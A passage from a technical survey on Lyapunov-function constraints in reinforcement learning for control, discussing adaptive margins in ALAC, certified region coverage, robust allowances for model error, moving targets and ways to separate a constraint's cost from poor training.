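The margin must also be achievable at every state. A margin of 0.1 allows a wide choice of actions at (1, 0) but none at (0.95, −0.4), where even the best action reduces V by only 9%, the worst case found earlier for this function. By the error formula in the section on linear models, the largest achievable margin, 0.09, tolerates model errors of up to 4.6% of the distance, so an engineer who expects larger errors needs a different V. The slack in budget-based methods and LBPO's caution parameter involve the same trade-off between protection and freedom to choose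 actions.

**A margin that adapts.** *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) sets the margin during training. Its algorithm, the Adaptive Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (ALAC), starts from the opposite complaint: a condition without a margin also admits policies that settle very slowly. It requires, on average over a batch,

L(next) − L(now) ≤ −k[L(now) − λL(next)],

where L is the critic. Collecting terms turns this into the familiar form:

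L(next) ≤ [(1 − k)/(1 − kλ)] L(now).

ALAC ties both k and λ to the weight m of its Lagrangian penalty, which it keeps between 0 and 1. It sets k = 1 − m, and λ equal to m or the discount factor, whichever is smaller. When m is the smaller one, the margin works out as

η = (1 − m)²/(1 − m + m²).

The required margin is 1% at m = 0.9, 33% at m = 0.5 and 89% at m = 0.1. While the policy meets the condition, m falls and the margin grows, but when the policy violates it, m rises and the margin shrinks. The algorithm therefore finds a feasible margin without manual calculation. For example, if the best policy can lower L by 9% per step on average, m settles near 0.73, where the required margin is also 9%.

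The whole batch shares one margin, so some states may still have no action that meets it. The weight m also scales the constraint's effect on the policy, so the constraint affects the policy least when the margin is strictest. The stability theorem uses an average over the stationary distribution and is circular in the same way as the theorem for the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC).

ALAC had a lower average cost than LAC on all ten simulated robot tasks, and a lower cost than SAC on nine. The exception was the cart-pole, where SAC's cost was 22.7 and ALAC's was 26.2. ALAC also uses a different critic from LAC, designed to make L zero at the target, so these results don't isolate the effect of the adaptive margin.

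### Sublevel sets cover too little

Even if V falls everywhere, a certificate covers only the sublevel set that fits inside the analysed region. With an unlimited motor, the policy u = −p − 2v brings the cart to rest from every position and velocity between −1 and 1. How much of that square a certificate covers depends on V and on the test:

| Function and test | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| p² + (p + v)², largest sublevel set that fits inside | 39% |
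| p² + pv + v², largest sublevel set that fits inside | 68% |
| p² + pv + v², with a check that the next state is also in the square | 80% |

The policy is the same in all three rows. A learner that may visit only certified states, like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues built, would never enter the remaining states, although they are also safe.

The last row uses the test that Yang and colleagues adopted, which needs no new V. If several functions certify the same policy, we can also take the union of their certified sets, since every state in any one of them converges. A more flexible V helps too, if its sublevel sets match the shape of the region of attraction. *Advanced Lyapunov functions for Lur'e systems* constructs such functions for linear systems with a nonlinear element in the feedback loop. Their sublevel sets may be non-convex or disconnected, and they underestimate the region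 less than ellipses do.

### Allowances for model error

A guarantee for a real system must account for model error. The grid and confidence allowances in the previous section do this by requiring a larger predicted decrease in V. If the errors turn out to be small, the policy performs worse than it needed to for the guarantee to hold.

At the state (1, −2), the cart's action filter required u ≥ 0.5, but an unmodelled push of 0.5 could cancel the whole decrease in the Lyapunov function. Guarding against that push raises the requirement to u ≥ 1. A motor limited to 1 must then run at full power in that state, even when nothing pushes the cart.

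Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, measure what such an allowance costs. They model a system as

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + Gw,

where w stands for both outside disturbances and modelling errors. Nothing is known about w except a limit on its size, which depends on the state and sometimes on the action. A convex solver finds a quadratic V together with a linear controller that lowers it at a set rate under the worst allowed w. V then stays fixed.

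The policy adds the output of a neural network to that of that linear controller, then projects the sum onto the nearest action that lowers V fast enough in the worst case. The linear controller always provides such an action. If the limit on w doesn't depend on the action, the projection is the filter formula from the section on imposing the condition, with one extra term for the worst disturbance. Training takes the projection into account, so the network learns how the filter will change its actions.

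Donti and colleagues trained the network with a planner that uses the true dynamics and with PPO, which does not. They also trained it with each method without the projection. The table gives the average loss over 50 episodes (lower is better), first under ordinary disturbances and then under disturbances chosen to do the most damage to each controller.

| System | Planner | Planner, constrained | PPO | PPO, constrained | Robust linear controller |
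|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, limit on w independent of the action | 16 / unstable | 69 / 1,111 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 | 253 / 1,009 |
| Synthetic, limit on w depends on the action | 15 / unstable | 69 / 1,855 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 | 199 / 1,900 |
| Cart-pole | 3.6 / unstable | 9.7 / 50.0 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 10.2 / 42.2 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 2.5 / 545.7 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 13.8 / 64.8 |
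| Microgrid | 0.60 / unstable | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.73 / 0.99 |

Under ordinary disturbances, the constraint multiplied the planner's loss by 2.7 to 4.6 on four systems and barely changed it on the microgrid. It raised PPO's loss by at most 57% and lowered it slightly on one system. But the constrained networks stayed stable under every attack, while the unconstrained ones either became unstable or had at least five times the loss of the better constrained network.

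The constrained networks also outperform the robust linear controller on all five systems under ordinary disturbances, even though both use the same V and the same allowance. So part of the conservatism of robust control comes from restricting the policy to be linear, and a network can remove that part without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee covers stability but does not bound the loss. Under adversarial disturbances, the constrained networks did worse than the robust linear controller in five of the ten comparisons, by a factor of nine in the worst case. The guarantee also requires w to stay within its limit. For the cart-pole and the drone, the limit holds only near the target, so Donti and colleagues chose starting states inside a sublevel set that fits within that region.

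### Moving targets

A V designed for a fixed target gives wrong results for a policy that follows a moving one. If the model ignores the target's acceleration, perfect tracking of an accelerating target counts as a violation, as shown in the section on linear models. Poor tracking can also pass the same test.

Let p and v be the cart's position and velocity errors relative to a reference that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, with V = p² + (p + v)² and the policy u = −p − 2v. The cart ends up following a metre behind at the same speed, so p = −1, v = 0 and u = 1. The model assumes the reference moves at constant speed and predicts that V will fall from 2 to 1.81 on the next step, so the test passes every time. But the reference speeds up as much as the cart, so V stays at 2 and the cart never catches up.

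Both mistakes disappear if the model includes the reference's acceleration. The policy can then use u = 1 − p − 2v, which brings the error to zero, and V falls as predicted. For periodic motions such as walking, engineers build V around the desired gait, as *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* does for a four-legged and a two-legged robot. This requires knowing the planned motion in advance. LC-SAC's model lacks this information, which may explain much of its lost return in 3D tracking.

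### How a good V speeds learning

The two-legged robot, however, provides some of the best evidence that a control Lyapunov function (CLF) can speed up learning. In the paper's simulation, doubling the mass of each link made the robot's existing walking controller fall within a few steps. With a CLF in the cost function, the learner greatly reduced the tracking error within 40,000 training steps. A learner penalized only for distance from the desired motion had not reached a similar level after 1.2 million. On a simulated four-legged robot, the corresponding figures were about 2,000 and 24,000 training steps.

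Westenbroek and colleagues also explain why a policy needs less precision when V is in the cost. Let Q(x) be the cost of being in state x. Suppose the lowest possible discounted cost from any x is at most C·Q(x), and the trained policy exceeds that lowest cost by at most δ·Q(x). The policy is stabilising if

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

With an ordinary cost, C is at least 1 because the total includes the first step. At γ = 0.9 and C = 6, the policy can be suboptimal by up to δ = 4. Adding the change in W to the cost leaves the inequality the same but lowers C. If at every state some action lowers W by at least the cost of that step, C is zero or less, and the largest allowed δ at γ = 0.9 rises to at least 10. At γ = 0 it is still at least 1, whereas the ordinary cost gives no guarantee.

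These learners could raise W if the reward justified it, so the results show how useful the information in a good V is but don't show that a strict constraint would be equally harmless.

### Telling conservatism from poor training

A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, because every policy it allows is also available without it. When a constrained learner does better than an unconstrained one, the unconstrained learner has failed to find its best policy. ALAC's lead over SAC and LC-SAC-Mean's gains on the cart-pole therefore come from the constraint's effect on training. If a constraint excludes the best policies but makes training more reliable, the two effects may cancel in the average score, hiding the loss in achievable return.

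One way to separate these causes of lost return is to test the best unconstrained policy. If it doesn't settle from some starting states, its extra return was not available to a stable policy. If it settles but V rises along the way, the constraint excludes a good stable policy, as with u = −4p − v. If V falls by the required margin everywhere, the policy satisfies the constraint, and the constrained learner should have found it.

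Training more than one algorithm under the same constraint also helps separate the constraint's effect from poor training. In Donti and colleagues' first synthetic system, the planner's loss rose from 16 to 69 when the constraint was added, but PPO reached 33 with the same V and projection. The constraint therefore accounts for an increase to at most 33, and the rest comes from poor training. By the same reasoning, the constraint explains a loss of at most 8.4 on the cart-pole and 8.3 on the drone, where the constrained planner had losses of 9.7 and 11.0.

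An easier check is to loosen the constraint, for example with a smaller margin or a longer horizon, and retrain. If the return doesn't change, that part of the constraint wasn't limiting it. This is easier to see with an action filter, because a filter that almost never changes an action can't be lowering the return much in the states the policy visits. With a Lagrangian penalty, a weight near zero also suggests that the constraint has little effect, but only if the weight can fall, and LC-SAC's hardly can.

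The spread between runs can also help distinguish a loss caused by the constraint from one caused by training. Perkins and Barto expected their restriction to exclude some better-performing behaviour, and a loss of that kind should appear in every run, however long training lasts. If the average is low because one run out of five collapsed, the cause is probably training.
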